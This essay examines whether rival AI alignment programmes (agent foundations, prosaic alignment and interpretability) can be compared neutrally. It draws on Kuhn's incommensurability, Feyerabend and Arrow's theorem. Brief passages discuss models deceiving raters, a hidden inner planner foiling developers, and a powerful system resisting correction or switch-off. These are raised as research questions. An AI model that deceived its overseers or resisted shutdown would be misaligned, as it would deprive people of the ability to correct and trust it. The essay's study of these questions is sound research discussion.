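# Can rival AI alignment programmes be judged by a neutral standard?

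## What counts as a rival alignment programme, and what would a neutral standard be?

AI alignment is the research field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. Much of it concerns systems more capable than today's, up to and beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Alignment researchers share the worry that a very capable system with the wrong aims could do irreversible harm, but they agree much less about how to respond. An alignment programme is a line of research with its own core assumptions, methods and list of problems, and its researchers form a school. Schools disagree about which problems matter and what would count as solving them, so one school may not accept another's verdict. A neutral standard would let someone compare programmes without first taking a side.

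### One proof, two receptions

In September 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of advanced AI, announced a proof about idealised reasoners. Logic already settles whether a conjecture is provable, or what a long computation will output, but a reasoner with limited time does not know the answer yet. The proof addresses the problem of what probability the reasoner should assign in the meantime. Standard probability theory is little help, because its ideal reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

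MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explains the solution, logical induction, by analogy with a stock market. Each logical sentence $\varphi$ is a share that pays \$1 if $\varphi$ is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for $\varphi$ on day $n$, $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$, is the price at which it will buy or sell that share, so a probability of 50% means a price of 50 cents. The reasoner passes the test if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limit on its losses can make unbounded profits by trading at these prices.

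That condition has several consequences. Suppose a mathematician's conjectures keep turning out true. If the reasoner kept assigning them low probabilities, a trader could buy every one and make unlimited profits, so the reasoner must learn to assign them high probabilities, often long before anyone has a proof. It also settles on a probability of about 10% that a digit of π too remote to compute is a 7. In the limit, its beliefs become perfectly consistent.

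The logical induction algorithm is computable but very inefficient, so MIRI described it as theoretical rather than practical. MIRI hoped it would help with alignment indirectly. For example, an AI system might learn what a person wants by watching them play chess. If the person blunders, the system should not conclude that they wanted to lose. To avoid that mistake, it needs a model of someone who has not worked out all the consequences of a move, and logical induction is a formal model of such a reasoner.

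Other researchers had little patience for work of this kind. In the first paper from the AI company Anthropic, researchers divided most alignment work into studies of very specialised systems, tests of one technique on a sub-problem, and work that was "rather speculative and theoretical". They argued that capable language models now existed, so anyone who could address the problem directly needed a good excuse not to. *What just happened?*, a critical history of the field by a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, quotes the passage.

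A blunter version came in 2025, when an anonymous reader replied at length to Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), which defended mathematical work on agents that proceeds without experiments. The reader, who disclaims any work in AI safety, argued that for every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, a million similar-looking ones don't, and that only observation can tell them apart. The reader also argued that models meant to hold for any architecture, algorithms or training data will probably fit the first powerful AI systems badly. A funder had also expressed doubts in a 2016 review of several MIRI papers.

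Neither the Anthropic passage nor the reader's comment is specifically about logical induction, and neither depends on a mistake in the proof. Someone can accept the proof and still think it is irrelevant to any system that anyone will build.

### Three programmes

Logical induction belongs to the agent foundations programme, whose core assumption is that nobody can make a powerful AI system reliably safe without first understanding what reasoning and goal-directed action are, whatever the system is made of. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* gives the aim as learning how to design agents that behave as intended even in situations their programmers never imagined. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) lists three ways real agents differ from idealised ones: they may meet copies of themselves, they may be able to interfere with the physical machinery that trains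 them, and they do not know everything their own beliefs imply. Logical induction addresses the third. The programme typically produces definitions or theorems. Altair describes spending days reading mathematics and trying to prove things, without ever thinking that an experiment was what he needed. The programme would succeed if it found the right concepts, such as that of a powerful agent that still accepts correction, and proved theorems that help engineers build one.

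Prosaic alignment starts from the machine learning that companies already use. The name comes from Paul Christiano, who had earlier co-written agent foundations papers. By "prosaic AGI" he meant AGI that people build without learning anything fundamentally new about the nature of intelligence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states the core assumption, which it calls "current paradigm continuation", that the present way of developing frontier AI will remain the main route to greater capability for the foreseeable future. On this assumption, safety measures should be ready for use at any time, in case highly capable AI arrives by that route.

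Prosaic alignment typically produces training methods with experimental results. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI used RLHF to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and its raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. The programme would succeed if it produced a highly capable system that behaved as intended because its overseers could tell its good actions from its bad ones, including actions too complex for an unaided person to check.

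Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. They assume that a trained network contains structure that people can find and describe. In a typical paper, they identify the components behind some behaviour in a particular network, then alter those components to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes interpretability as the auditing of opaque model mechanisms. This suggests that success would mean being able to inspect a well-behaved model and tell whether it behaves well for the right reasons. Interpretability researchers experiment on existing models, as prosaic researchers do, but they put less trust in behaviour alone.

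These borders depend partly on who draws them. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reports five clusters in the alignment literature. It puts agent foundations under foundational work and groups interpretability with the alignment of large language models. Programmes can also be combined. *What just happened?* proposes using agent foundations to align ordinary neural networks, an option that Christiano's division of the field left out.

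It isn't obvious, then, that the three programmes are rivals, and Altair doesn't treat them as such. On Altair's account, agent foundations is one job among many, and experiments are useful for studying how to interpret existing models or in what ways those models are dangerous. Two programmes can divide the work as long as each one's assumptions allow the other to succeed.

The programmes' core assumptions conflict. If existing models do not show the phenomenon that matters, as Altair believes of the agents he studies, then a training method that works on them has passed a weak test. If AGI does arrive through present methods, a theory that is never connected to neural networks may not apply to it. The programmes also compete for the same limited money and researchers. They are rivals to the extent that these things are true.

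### Paradigm, normal science, research programme

The vocabulary for such disputes comes mostly from two philosophers of science. Thomas Kuhn used *paradigm* for the model solutions, concepts and standards that a scientific community shares. *Normal science* is research that solves the puzzles an accepted paradigm sets; *The Denario project* (2025), a paper on AI agents for scientific discovery, describes it as routine puzzle-solving. Imre Lakatos instead spoke of a *research programme*, a series of theories that share a hard core of claims their defenders will not give up.

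AI researchers also use "paradigm" in another sense. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses "current paradigm" to mean a suite of techniques for building AI. People could agree completely on that suite and still share no standards for judging alignment research. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a glossary entry from an agent foundations group, uses Kuhn's sense when it reports that people often call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it lacks agreed concepts and methods. Kuhn called the lack of a common measure between two bodies of research "incommensurability".

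### Results, judgement and whole programmes

People who ask whether alignment research is any good may have three different objects in mind.

The smallest thing to judge is a single result. Any competent mathematician can check the proof of logical induction, whatever they think of MIRI, and an outsider could likewise rerun the comparison between InstructGPT and GPT-3. Logical induction also answered a question that MIRI had already posed. MIRI had formalised two requirements on a reasoner: recognising logical relationships between claims, and recognising statistical patterns in them. Its simple methods for meeting one had clashed with its simple methods for meeting the other, but logical induction met both.

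Outsiders cannot so easily check whether a sound result is progress on alignment. *What just happened?* grants that the early work on RLHF was impressive engineering, but objects that very little distinguishes it from what a far-sighted person who cared only about making AI more capable would have done. More measurements of rater preference won't settle that objection, because it concerns what the measurements are for.

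A researcher's judgement, meaning the ability to foresee developments and pick problems worth working on, has to be assessed separately, and the natural evidence for it is a track record. *What just happened?* credits Christiano with correctly predicting, against MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, that AI would approach superhuman ability much more slowly than Yudkowsky had first predicted. It also complains that people treated Christiano's successful predictions as support for the research directions and overall strategy of OpenAI, where he then worked. The author openly criticises the AI companies and tells much of this from memory, so the history may be one-sided. The complaint is still logically sound, because someone can forecast the pace of AI well and back a method that fails, and good forecasts are even weaker evidence for an employer's strategy.

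A whole programme is the hardest thing to evaluate. Backing one means claiming that advanced AI will turn out safer if researchers pursue that programme than it otherwise would. The direct test would be to build the advanced system with the programme's help and see whether it is safe, but the systems that matter most do not exist yet. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports a relatively broad consensus that human-level AGI still needs missing ingredients, such as the ability to keep learning after training, though it counts many of these as evolutions of present methods. Altair also argues against waiting for this test. Altair considers powerful agents fatally dangerous by default and concludes that nobody should build one just to learn the result.

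Evidence therefore has to come from weaker systems, and the schools disagree about how much these reveal about stronger ones. Some critics of the older fears argue that language models show no sign of a hidden inner planner that would see through its developers' plans and foil them, and that their training could never produce one. They infer that the fears were mistaken. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* accepts the premise but argues that real AGI would have such a planner, so language models are not on the way to AGI.

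The anonymous reader who answered Altair had a good reply to this kind of argument. Humans already exist, and they are generally intelligent and at least sometimes act as agents. Current models are easy to query and partly agentic. If a theory of agency doesn't help explain either, we have little reason to trust it on the first AGI. That seems to me the right demand, because a theory can meet it before AGI exists.

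Altair answers that people worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer, and thinks a lifetime among human agents provides enough observations to start theorising about agency. The reader replies that computation may be unusually easy to formalise, and that people remember the mathematics that later proved useful and forget the rest. Another commenter points out that people forget most experiments too. Each side can find precedents in the history of science, but these don't show whether agency is a subject where theory can come before experiment.

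### What "neutral standard" can mean

The strongest kind of neutral standard is a *ranking rule*, a formula that ranks programmes by their scores on agreed criteria. Kuhn doubted that science has one. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), he held that scientists choose between frameworks using shared but imprecise values, such as accuracy, scope and simplicity, and not by a single decision procedure.

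A *shared test* is a weaker requirement, a task or prediction whose outcome rival schools agree in advance to accept. They need to agree in advance because a school that sees the outcome first can always find a reason why it didn't count. A shared test can settle one question without settling how the programmes rank overall. It also needs willing parties, and a researcher who cannot think of a relevant experiment on existing models cannot propose one.

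In the weakest sense, a neutral standard is a *fair procedure*, a way of conducting criticism that favours no school, whatever the verdict. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes norms of roughly this type, including transparency, claims in proportion to the evidence, and organised scepticism. But even a procedure can favour one school. The same paper adds a criterion to Kuhn's values, a safety margin under worst-case uncertainty, and recommends applying it through adversarial evaluation and structured safety arguments. Prosaic researchers have models they can submit for such testing, while an agent foundations researcher with a theorem about systems that do not exist has much less to submit.

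Whether a neutral standard exists may depend on which of these senses is meant and on what is being judged. Both schools already share a test for the validity of a proof, because they accept the same rules of inference. A shared test of a researcher's judgement is possible wherever people write down their predictions before the event. For a whole programme, we can't observe the decisive outcome, and a ranking rule would need the schools to agree on how much success with present systems should count, which is much of what divides them. A fair procedure looks more attainable there, but it could be completed without changing any school's position, which would give a funder little help in dividing a budget.

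## What is incommensurability, and do alignment programmes show it?

The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry. No unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, because $\sqrt{2}$, the ratio between them, is not a ratio of whole numbers. In 1962 Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, then colleagues at Berkeley, each applied the word to scientific theories. If rival alignment programmes are incommensurable in their sense, that would help explain why a sound proof or a careful experiment can fail to persuade researchers in another school, and it would limit what a neutral standard could achieve. But Kuhn and Feyerabend meant different things by the word, and Kuhn kept revising his version until he died.

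### Kuhn's three strands

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that supporters of competing paradigms always talk at least slightly at cross-purposes. He gave three reasons and treated them as belonging together, although a dispute can involve one without the others.

One reason is that the two sides disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected any account of motion to explain what makes bodies attract each other. Ptolemy had explained the motion of the planets by crystalline spheres in contact with one another, and Descartes by vortices of matter. Newton gave a law of gravitational attraction with no mechanism behind it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* reports that many people at first rejected his theory for that reason. By the time Coulomb proposed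 his law of attraction between electric charges, physicists still had no mechanism for gravity, but they had stopped asking for one. Nobody minded that Coulomb's law also lacked a mechanism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* adds that its resemblance to Newton's law even counted in its favour.

Kuhn also argued that scientific words change their meaning, and sometimes what they apply to. Ptolemy classed the sun as a planet but not the earth, while Copernicus did the reverse. If a Copernican told a Ptolemaic colleague that planets orbit the sun, the colleague would take this to imply that the sun orbits itself, which is incoherent rather than merely false.

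Kuhn's third claim was that scientists with different training see different things in the same scene. Joseph Priestley called a gas he had isolated dephlogisticated air, meaning air without phlogiston, the substance many chemists thought burning bodies gave off. Antoine Lavoisier called the same gas oxygen. Kuhn wrote that Lavoisier saw oxygen where Priestley saw dephlogisticated air. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly calls this example "rather stretched". The gas is colourless, and both men could watch a candle burn in it. They disagreed about what the gas was, which is a difference in concepts. Kuhn went further and said that supporters of competing paradigms work in different worlds, though he admitted he could not explain in what sense.

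### Kuhn loss

When standards change, a problem that the old paradigm treated as vital may become obsolete or even unscientific, and a phenomenon that scientists thought they had explained may lose its explanation. Philosophers call this Kuhn loss. The standard example is the question of what causes gravitational attraction. Physicists dismissed it as illegitimate once they accepted Newton's theory, but it came back when general relativity offered an answer, so a discarded problem may have been a good one.

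Kuhn thought these losses were limited. In his view, a new paradigm was worth adopting only if it solved most of the puzzles that had brought the old one into crisis. He also expected it to keep nearly all of its predecessor's ability to solve quantitative problems, so any losses would be mainly in qualitative explanation. On balance, then, a revolution increases the number and importance of the puzzles that science can solve. Kuhn counted this as progress, though he denied that it brought theories closer to the truth.

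Striking that balance requires weighing the puzzles against each other, and Kuhn held that there are no rules for doing so. A Cartesian who cared more about the cause of attraction than about planetary orbits could have seen the same gains and losses and called Newton's physics a step backwards.

### From different worlds to untranslatable words

Kuhn denied that scientists choose between paradigms irrationally and that incommensurable theories cannot be compared, though many readers took him to mean both. In *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, Sankey (1993) traces how Kuhn narrowed his claim over the years. In 1962 Kuhn used "incommensurability" to cover differences in standards, concepts and perception together. In the 1970s he wrote mainly about translation. By 1983 he had arrived at "local incommensurability", the view that most terms shared by two theories keep their meaning,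 and translation fails only for a small group of terms defined by reference to one another.

"Phlogiston" belongs to such a group. A modern chemist can describe many of the situations in which an eighteenth-century chemist would have used the word. But explaining it fully also requires "principle" and "element" in senses that modern chemistry has abandoned, so a learner must learn these words together.

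Kuhn argued that scientists cannot simply add the old words to the new vocabulary, because two kinds in a scientific classification may not partly overlap. Either one contains the other, as animals include dogs, or they have no members in common, as with dogs and cats. Ptolemy's planets and Copernicus's planets break this rule. Mars belongs to both kinds, but the sun belongs only to Ptolemy's and the earth only to Copernicus's, so no single classification can contain both kinds.

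Kuhn said that this had been his idea all along, at least about language. Sankey answers that it was far from obvious in the 1962 book.

People can learn words they can't translate, as bilingual people do. As a graduate student, Kuhn found Aristotle's physics nonsensical until he realised that Aristotle's word for motion also covered growth and other kinds of change. Incommensurable things can still be compared. Anyone can compare the diagonal of a square with its side as precisely as they like. The diagonal is about 7/5 as long as the side, more exactly 17/12, and more exactly still 41/29, but no unit measures both exactly. Similarly, Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers could both predict where Mars would appear on a given night, and an observer could check which prediction came closer.

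Two of these later changes matter for alignment. The 1962 version concerned paradigms that succeed one another, but alignment programmes exist at the same time. Kuhn later came to think that specialities existing side by side could also be incommensurable, because each teaches its members its own way of classifying things. He also stopped using the word for differences in standards, which philosophers now discuss separately as "methodological incommensurability".

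### Feyerabend's crucial test

Feyerabend's version was more extreme. He held that a theory determines the meaning of every term scientists use to test it. To an Aristotelian, "the ball fell down" means that the ball was moving towards its natural place. To a Newtonian, it means that gravity pulled the ball towards the earth's centre of mass. Both can deduce the sentence from their own theories, but because they mean different things by it, no prediction of one theory can strictly contradict a prediction of the other. This is all Feyerabend meant by incommensurability, and he applied the term only to theories general enough to imply a whole picture of what exists. On his view, Ptolemy's and Copernicus's theories were not incommensurable.

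Feyerabend argued that experiments could still decide between two such theories. His example was Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles suspended in a liquid. Scientists had known about the jiggling long before it counted against any theory. Classical thermodynamics described heat and temperature without reference to molecules, and it gave no reason to see the jiggling as a problem. The kinetic theory held that heat is the motion of molecules. Einstein used it to predict how far random collisions should move the particles, and Jean Perrin's experiments confirmed the prediction.

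Brownian motion became evidence against the classical theory only then. Perrin had not contradicted any of that theory's predictions in the strict logical sense, because the two theories gave different meanings to the words needed to state the contradiction. But the kinetic theory had correctly predicted something that its rival could not explain, and Feyerabend thought this was enough to prefer it. The two camps needed only to accept the same measurements, even if they disagreed about how to describe what the particles were doing.

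Feyerabend concluded that scientists should welcome incommensurable rivals to an established theory, because anyone without an alternative will miss some of the evidence against the theory. This is a reason not to let any alignment school be the only judge of its own work. But his test cannot force anyone to concede, because, as he accepted, defenders of a sufficiently general theory can always protect it with ad hoc adjustments.

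### Objections from translation and reference

Dudley Shapere, an early critic, asked whether incommensurable theories could be rivals at all. If they share no meanings, it is unclear what they disagree about. In *Incommensurability*, Sankey (2006) considers two other objections the strongest.

Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of an untranslatable language makes sense. Kuhn describes in modern English what scientists believed before a revolution, and if he succeeds, he seems to have translated their language. If every attempt to translate some sounds failed, it would also be hard to tell whether they were an untranslatable language or not a language at all. Davidson thought the idea relied on separating a conceptual scheme from the content it organises, and he denied that anyone could make sense of that separation.

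The objection is strong against the idea of two languages with nothing in common, but Kuhn's local thesis concerns only a few technical terms, and a person can understand a term without having an equivalent for it. When Kuhn explains "phlogiston", he teaches the reader an old word rather than replacing it with a modern one.

Israel Scheffler objected that two expressions can differ in sense and still refer to the same thing. Suppose "dephlogisticated air" and "oxygen" both refer to the gas in Priestley's jar. Then chemists who use the two terms are making conflicting claims about one gas, and an experiment on it can bear on both claims. The objection works less well for "planet", whose reference changed along with its sense.

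Hilary Putnam and others later gave the objection further support with a causal theory of reference, on which a word refers to whatever its first users were in contact with when they introduced it. Later speakers inherit the reference, even if their beliefs about the thing change completely. Sankey notes that pointing at a sample does not settle which kind of thing the speaker means, so some description is also needed. He adds that the theory must allow for words that refer to nothing and words whose reference does shift. Philosophers have responded with theories in which causes and descriptions together fix reference, and Sankey thinks these leave little room for radical breaks between theories.

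All of these objections are about meaning, so they do not affect Kuhn's point about Newton. Two physicists can agree on what every word refers to and still disagree about whether a law of attraction without a mechanism is good physics. The claim that standards differ is therefore the part of Kuhn's 1962 thesis that has survived best, and such differences are also the easiest kind of incommensurability to find in alignment.

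### "Alignment", "AGI" and "feature"

Alignment researchers use the same words in different senses. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, observe that people in AI safety often describe toxic speech, hallucinations and unauthorised actions by AI agents as models being "misaligned" with human values. They object that a fully aligned end state is unreachable because nobody can list all the possible uses and outputs of a general-purpose model. In MIRI's research agenda, alignment required good behaviour even in situations nobody had foreseen, so it could not depend on such a list. A chatbot that insults a user is misaligned in the first sense, but one that has never insulted anyone may still be misaligned in MIRI's sense, because nobody knows what it would do with more power.

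"Deception" and "goal" also have looser and stricter senses. On a loose definition, a model might count as deceptive because training has taught it to give answers that human raters wrongly approve. On a stricter one, it would also have to represent the truth and give a false answer in order to achieve some goal. "Goal" can mean a pattern that helps people predict the model's behaviour, or, more strictly, something that a planner inside the model searches for ways to achieve. A researcher using the loose senses will find deception in systems where one using the strict senses finds none.

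The disagreement over "AGI" looks more like the one about planets. Christiano's "prosaic AGI" can have any internal workings, whereas *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* reserves "AGI" for systems with a planner. The two uses group systems differently, and whether today's experiments are evidence about AGI depends partly on which use someone adopts.

None of this amounts to incommensurability in Kuhn's later sense. As Sankey points out, a change of meaning does not by itself prevent translation, because a phrase can express the meaning of a missing word. "Alignment in the sense of not insulting users" is clumsy, but both schools understand it. Defining terms would remove most of the confusion, but not the disagreement about which kind of alignment is worth working on.

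The most promising case of untranslatable vocabulary comes from within mechanistic interpretability. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) says the field treats "features" as the fundamental units of a neural network but has no satisfactory definition of a feature. His team works on parameter decomposition, which breaks a network's parameters into components that add up to the original network. The components should be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's behaviour on any given input. Sharkey calls these components "mechanisms" and makes them the basic units, defining features as properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms. "Representation" and "circuit" would presumably need redefining as well, which is the sort of interdependence that Kuhn had in mind.

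Adam Shai, commenting on the post, tried the translation by replacing "parameter decomposition" in Sharkey's paragraphs with "activation decomposition", his label for the way interpretability researchers already broke down a network's internal activity. With a few words changed, the argument still read well. Shai asked why decomposing parameters should be fundamentally different, and suggested that researchers had been using words like "feature" and "representation" loosely.

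The translation does leave something out. Parameter components have to add up to the network's own parameters, which limits how finely anyone can divide them. The usual methods for dividing up activations have no such limit. But this difference can be explained in two sentences that people on both sides can understand. Kuhn's local incommensurability may exist elsewhere in alignment, but this example does not show it.

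### Proof, experiment and dropped problems

The two sides do have different standards. Altair is content to work without experiments, while Anthropic's researchers wanted work on actual language models. Each side understands what the other does, but they disagree about what a contribution has to include, much as Newton and the Cartesians did.

Interpretability researchers have had this kind of dispute among themselves. According to Sharkey, parts of the deep learning community doubted in the field's early years that neural networks contained any interesting structure, so finding and documenting some was a legitimate contribution in itself. Later researchers also tried to put their methods to practical use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the field should measure its progress by empirical feedback on tasks relevant to safety. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects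 that this makes interpretability compete with methods that take fewer resources and never look inside the model, so that work survives by scoring well, whether or not anyone has understood the model better. The pragmatists resemble the Newtonians in that they can do without a full account of the mechanism if a technique reliably predicts or controls a model's behaviour, while their critic still wants that account.

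Different standards lead to different lists of problems. Logical uncertainty, the problem that logical induction addresses, was central for MIRI but does not arise for a team that trains a model on human preferences. When a user asks the model about a remote digit of π, it will give some answer, and the team can test whether its stated confidence is reasonable without a general theory of what that confidence should be. A researcher who moves from agent foundations to prosaic alignment, as Christiano did, can stop working on the problem without having solved it or learned that it was unimportant.

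That looks like Kuhn loss only to the person who moves. The field has not replaced one paradigm with another, and some researchers still work on agent foundations. Kuhn also expected a successor to take over a stock of quantitative solutions from its predecessor, which prosaic alignment has not done with agent foundations. The history of attraction suggests that funders should use some caution when the most popular programme drops a problem. Its researchers do not need the answer for their own work, but someone may need it later.

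### What the schools see

There is less evidence that members of rival schools perceive different things. They can read the same transcripts of a model's behaviour and agree on which answers InstructGPT's raters preferred. They disagree about what such facts imply for future systems.

A better case for Kuhn's perceptual strand comes from interpretability, where researchers often have to decide what a component of a network responds to. *mech interp lacks good paradigms* contains an imaginary report on a component that becomes more active when a system gets warmer, but also when two gases mix. The researcher decides that it must be "polysemantic", meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. But entropy rises in both situations, so the component may be tracking a single quantity for which the researcher has no concept.

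Everyone would still agree on when the component becomes active and how strongly. Having the concept of entropy would change only whether they counted one pattern or two. This is close to Feyerabend's case, where a new theory turns a familiar observation into evidence. But alignment programmes are not incommensurable by his definition, because they are proposals for making AI safe, and members of rival programmes can agree about what the world contains.

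### Is the field pre-paradigmatic?

A revolution in Kuhn's sense overthrows an existing paradigm, and people often say that alignment has never had one. In what Kuhn called the pre-paradigm period of a science, competing schools have different procedures, theories and even metaphysical assumptions. Progress is slow even within each school, because its members spend much of their effort arguing with the others about fundamentals.

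Dovetail does not take the label to mean that the field is in complete disorder. It says researchers broadly agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems, and agent foundations is trying to find a paradigm for them. This is why many of its own research problems involve looking for definitions.

Sharkey rejects the label for mechanistic interpretability, which he says took almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of mind through networks of simple units. The borrowed concepts include the idea that networks represent things, and that a representation can be spread over many neurons. Interpretability researchers look for the inputs that most excite an artificial neuron, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with biological neurons in 1959. They disable parts of a network to see what changes, as neuroscientists do by cooling or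 burning parts of a brain. Researchers in the two fields even value similar discoveries, such as the neuron neuroscientists found that responded to Jennifer Aniston and the one interpretability researchers later found for Donald Trump.

Within this inherited paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two "waves", each with its own smaller crisis. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers studied individual neurons but found that many responded to several unrelated things, possibly because networks represent more features than they have neurons. In the second wave, researchers therefore used sparse dictionary learning to separate the features that neurons had mixed together. By 2025 this approach had accumulated anomalies too. Dictionaries that were too small missed features, and in larger ones, features that had looked basic split into smaller ones. Sharkey believed that a second crisis had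 begun. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* also suggests parameter decomposition as a way out, so Sharkey had a stake in the diagnosis, although he says that his method is not yet a new wave.

His history makes a good case that interpretability has a tradition. Whether that tradition is a paradigm depends on what one compares it with, as Sharkey admits. Someone who views interpretability as a branch of machine learning, where it has struggled for recognition, could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic. *mech interp lacks good paradigms* is more critical of the tradition. It recalls a thought experiment in which researchers apply the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor, which people already understand completely. Disabling its parts one at a time fails to reveal how it works. A field can therefore have shared methods that are unsuited to its subject.

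In the comments on Sharkey's post, Shai asked what anyone should do differently if the label "pre-paradigmatic" were wrong. He guessed that people who use it often mean only that the field has no good paradigm. Sharkey doubted that the question mattered much for action. Another commenter, TsviBT, asked what word to use instead for a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter.

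The answer makes some difference to evaluation. Researchers who share a paradigm can judge a new result by its similarity to past work they all admire, as physicists judged Coulomb's law by its resemblance to Newton's law of gravitation. Two interpretability researchers can often do this with a newly discovered neuron. But interpretability researchers share few admired examples with agent foundations researchers, so such comparisons do little to help a funder choose between schools.

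Some alignment researchers do not want the whole field to settle on one paradigm. A paradigm built around an abstraction such as agency might take decades to mature, and advanced AI may arrive sooner. Fixing a definition of the problem now could exclude whatever researchers do not yet understand. On this view, the field should keep several paradigms and ask researchers to state what kind of AI their work assumes and what they mean by good behaviour. That would make the work easier to compare, but it would not establish which assumptions to prefer.

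Others want a common paradigm but disagree about how to get one. One suggestion is that researchers should spend a lot of time explaining their ways of thinking to each other. A competing reading of Kuhn holds that schools did not become dominant by explaining themselves until everyone agreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a pre-paradigm period ends when one school solves problems that the competing schools share, impressively enough to win over their members. An ambitious alignment researcher should therefore find out which problems the other schools consider important and solve one of them.

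This is good advice, and it comes closer to a neutral standard than anything else in Kuhn, because it lets a programme's rivals choose the problem. It also explains why neither of the best-known successes has united the field. Logical induction solved a problem that MIRI had set itself and that prosaic researchers had little use for. RLHF made language models far more helpful, but agent foundations researchers never thought that making them helpful was the hard part of alignment.

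The advice works only if the rivals also agree on what would count as a solution. Both schools want to know how to build a powerful system that still accepts correction. An agent foundations researcher might offer a theorem about idealised agents, and a prosaic researcher might offer a trained model that lets its developers switch it off in every test. The agent foundations researcher could object that the model has not yet had the power to resist, and the prosaic researcher could object that nobody will ever build the agent in the theorem.

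## If researchers share their criteria, why do they rank programmes differently?

A researcher who wants a theorem and one who wants a tested model seem to be applying different criteria. Kuhn argued in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) that people can reach the same deadlock even when they share all their criteria. He thought scientists have largely the same good reasons for their choices, but that these reasons do not form a rule for choosing.

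### Five shared values

Kuhn listed five characteristics of a good theory. It should be accurate, with consequences that agree with existing experiments and observations. It should be consistent, both with itself and with accepted theories about related parts of nature. It should have broad scope, explaining much more than its author first intended. It should be simple, bringing order to facts that would otherwise look unconnected. And it should be fruitful, leading scientists to new phenomena or to unnoticed relations among known ones. (Lakatos's main test of a research programme, whether it predicts new facts, is close to fruitfulness.) Kuhn didn't claim the list was complete, and he agreed with traditional philosophers of science that such criteria are vital when scientists choose between an established theory and a new one.

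Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists can share a criterion such as simplicity and still apply it differently to the same case, because each criterion is vague. Calculating where a planet would be on a given night, which was what professional astronomers did, took about as much work with Copernicus's system as with Ptolemy's. But Copernicus's system was simpler for explaining the rough pattern of the planets' motion, such as why they sometimes seem to move backwards, because it needed only one circle per planet and Ptolemy's needed two.

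The criteria also conflict. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the accepted physics, which explained falling stones and water pumps by assuming a stationary earth. Copernicus's system was not more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Kuhn points out that nobody would have made those revisions without a reason other than accuracy to prefer a sun-centred system.

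Even a single criterion, such as accuracy, can favour both sides. The oxygen theory explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which the phlogiston theory had barely addressed. The phlogiston theory explained why metals are much more alike than their ores, which the oxygen theory could not. To judge which theory was more accurate, a chemist had to decide which facts mattered more. Kuhn held that chemists could disagree about that without violating any scientific standard.

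Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, observes that splitting a criterion can remove this sort of vagueness. "Simplicity" becomes ease of calculation and economy of mathematics, each of which is clear enough. But the two new criteria must then be weighed against each other, so weighting is the deeper problem.

Alignment researchers could split one of their shared criteria, relevance to AI, in the same way, into relevance to today's systems and relevance to far more capable ones. With rigour, that makes three criteria that agent foundations researchers and prosaic researchers could both accept, at least in principle.

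### Arrow's theorem

Kuhn thought that nobody had made any progress on the weighting problem. Okasha used a theorem from economics to ask whether it has any acceptable solution. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow had studied how a society might combine its members' preferences into a single ranking of the options. Okasha treats each criterion like a voter. A voter ranks candidates from best to worst, and we can likewise rank programmes from most to least rigorous. A rule for judging programmes would combine these rankings, one for each criterion, into an overall ranking.

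Arrow proposed four conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. For alignment programmes they would be:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule produces an overall ranking, whatever the rankings on the separate criteria.
- *Weak Pareto*: a programme that beats another on every criterion also ranks above it overall.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall order of two programmes depends only on how those two compare on each criterion, so the position of any other programme makes no difference.
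- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no criterion on which a lead always guarantees a higher place overall.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are three or more options. An example with three invented programmes shows why.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigour | A | B | C |
| Bearing on today's systems | B | C | A |
| Bearing on far more capable systems | C | A | B |

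The obvious rule, ranking one programme above another if it wins on most criteria, can produce a circle instead of a ranking. Suppose three programmes are compared on rigour, on how well they work for today's systems, and on how well they would work for far more capable ones. A beats B on rigour and far more capable systems, B beats C on rigour and today's systems, and C beats A on both kinds of system. The rule then puts A above B, B above C, and C above A.

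A funder might instead award two points for each first place and one for each second, which gives all three programmes three points. If new experiments then show that C has less bearing on today's systems than A, the order on that criterion becomes B, A, C, and A has four points, B three and C two. The new evidence about C has moved A ahead of B, even though A and B compare exactly as they did before on every criterion, so the points system breaks the independence condition.

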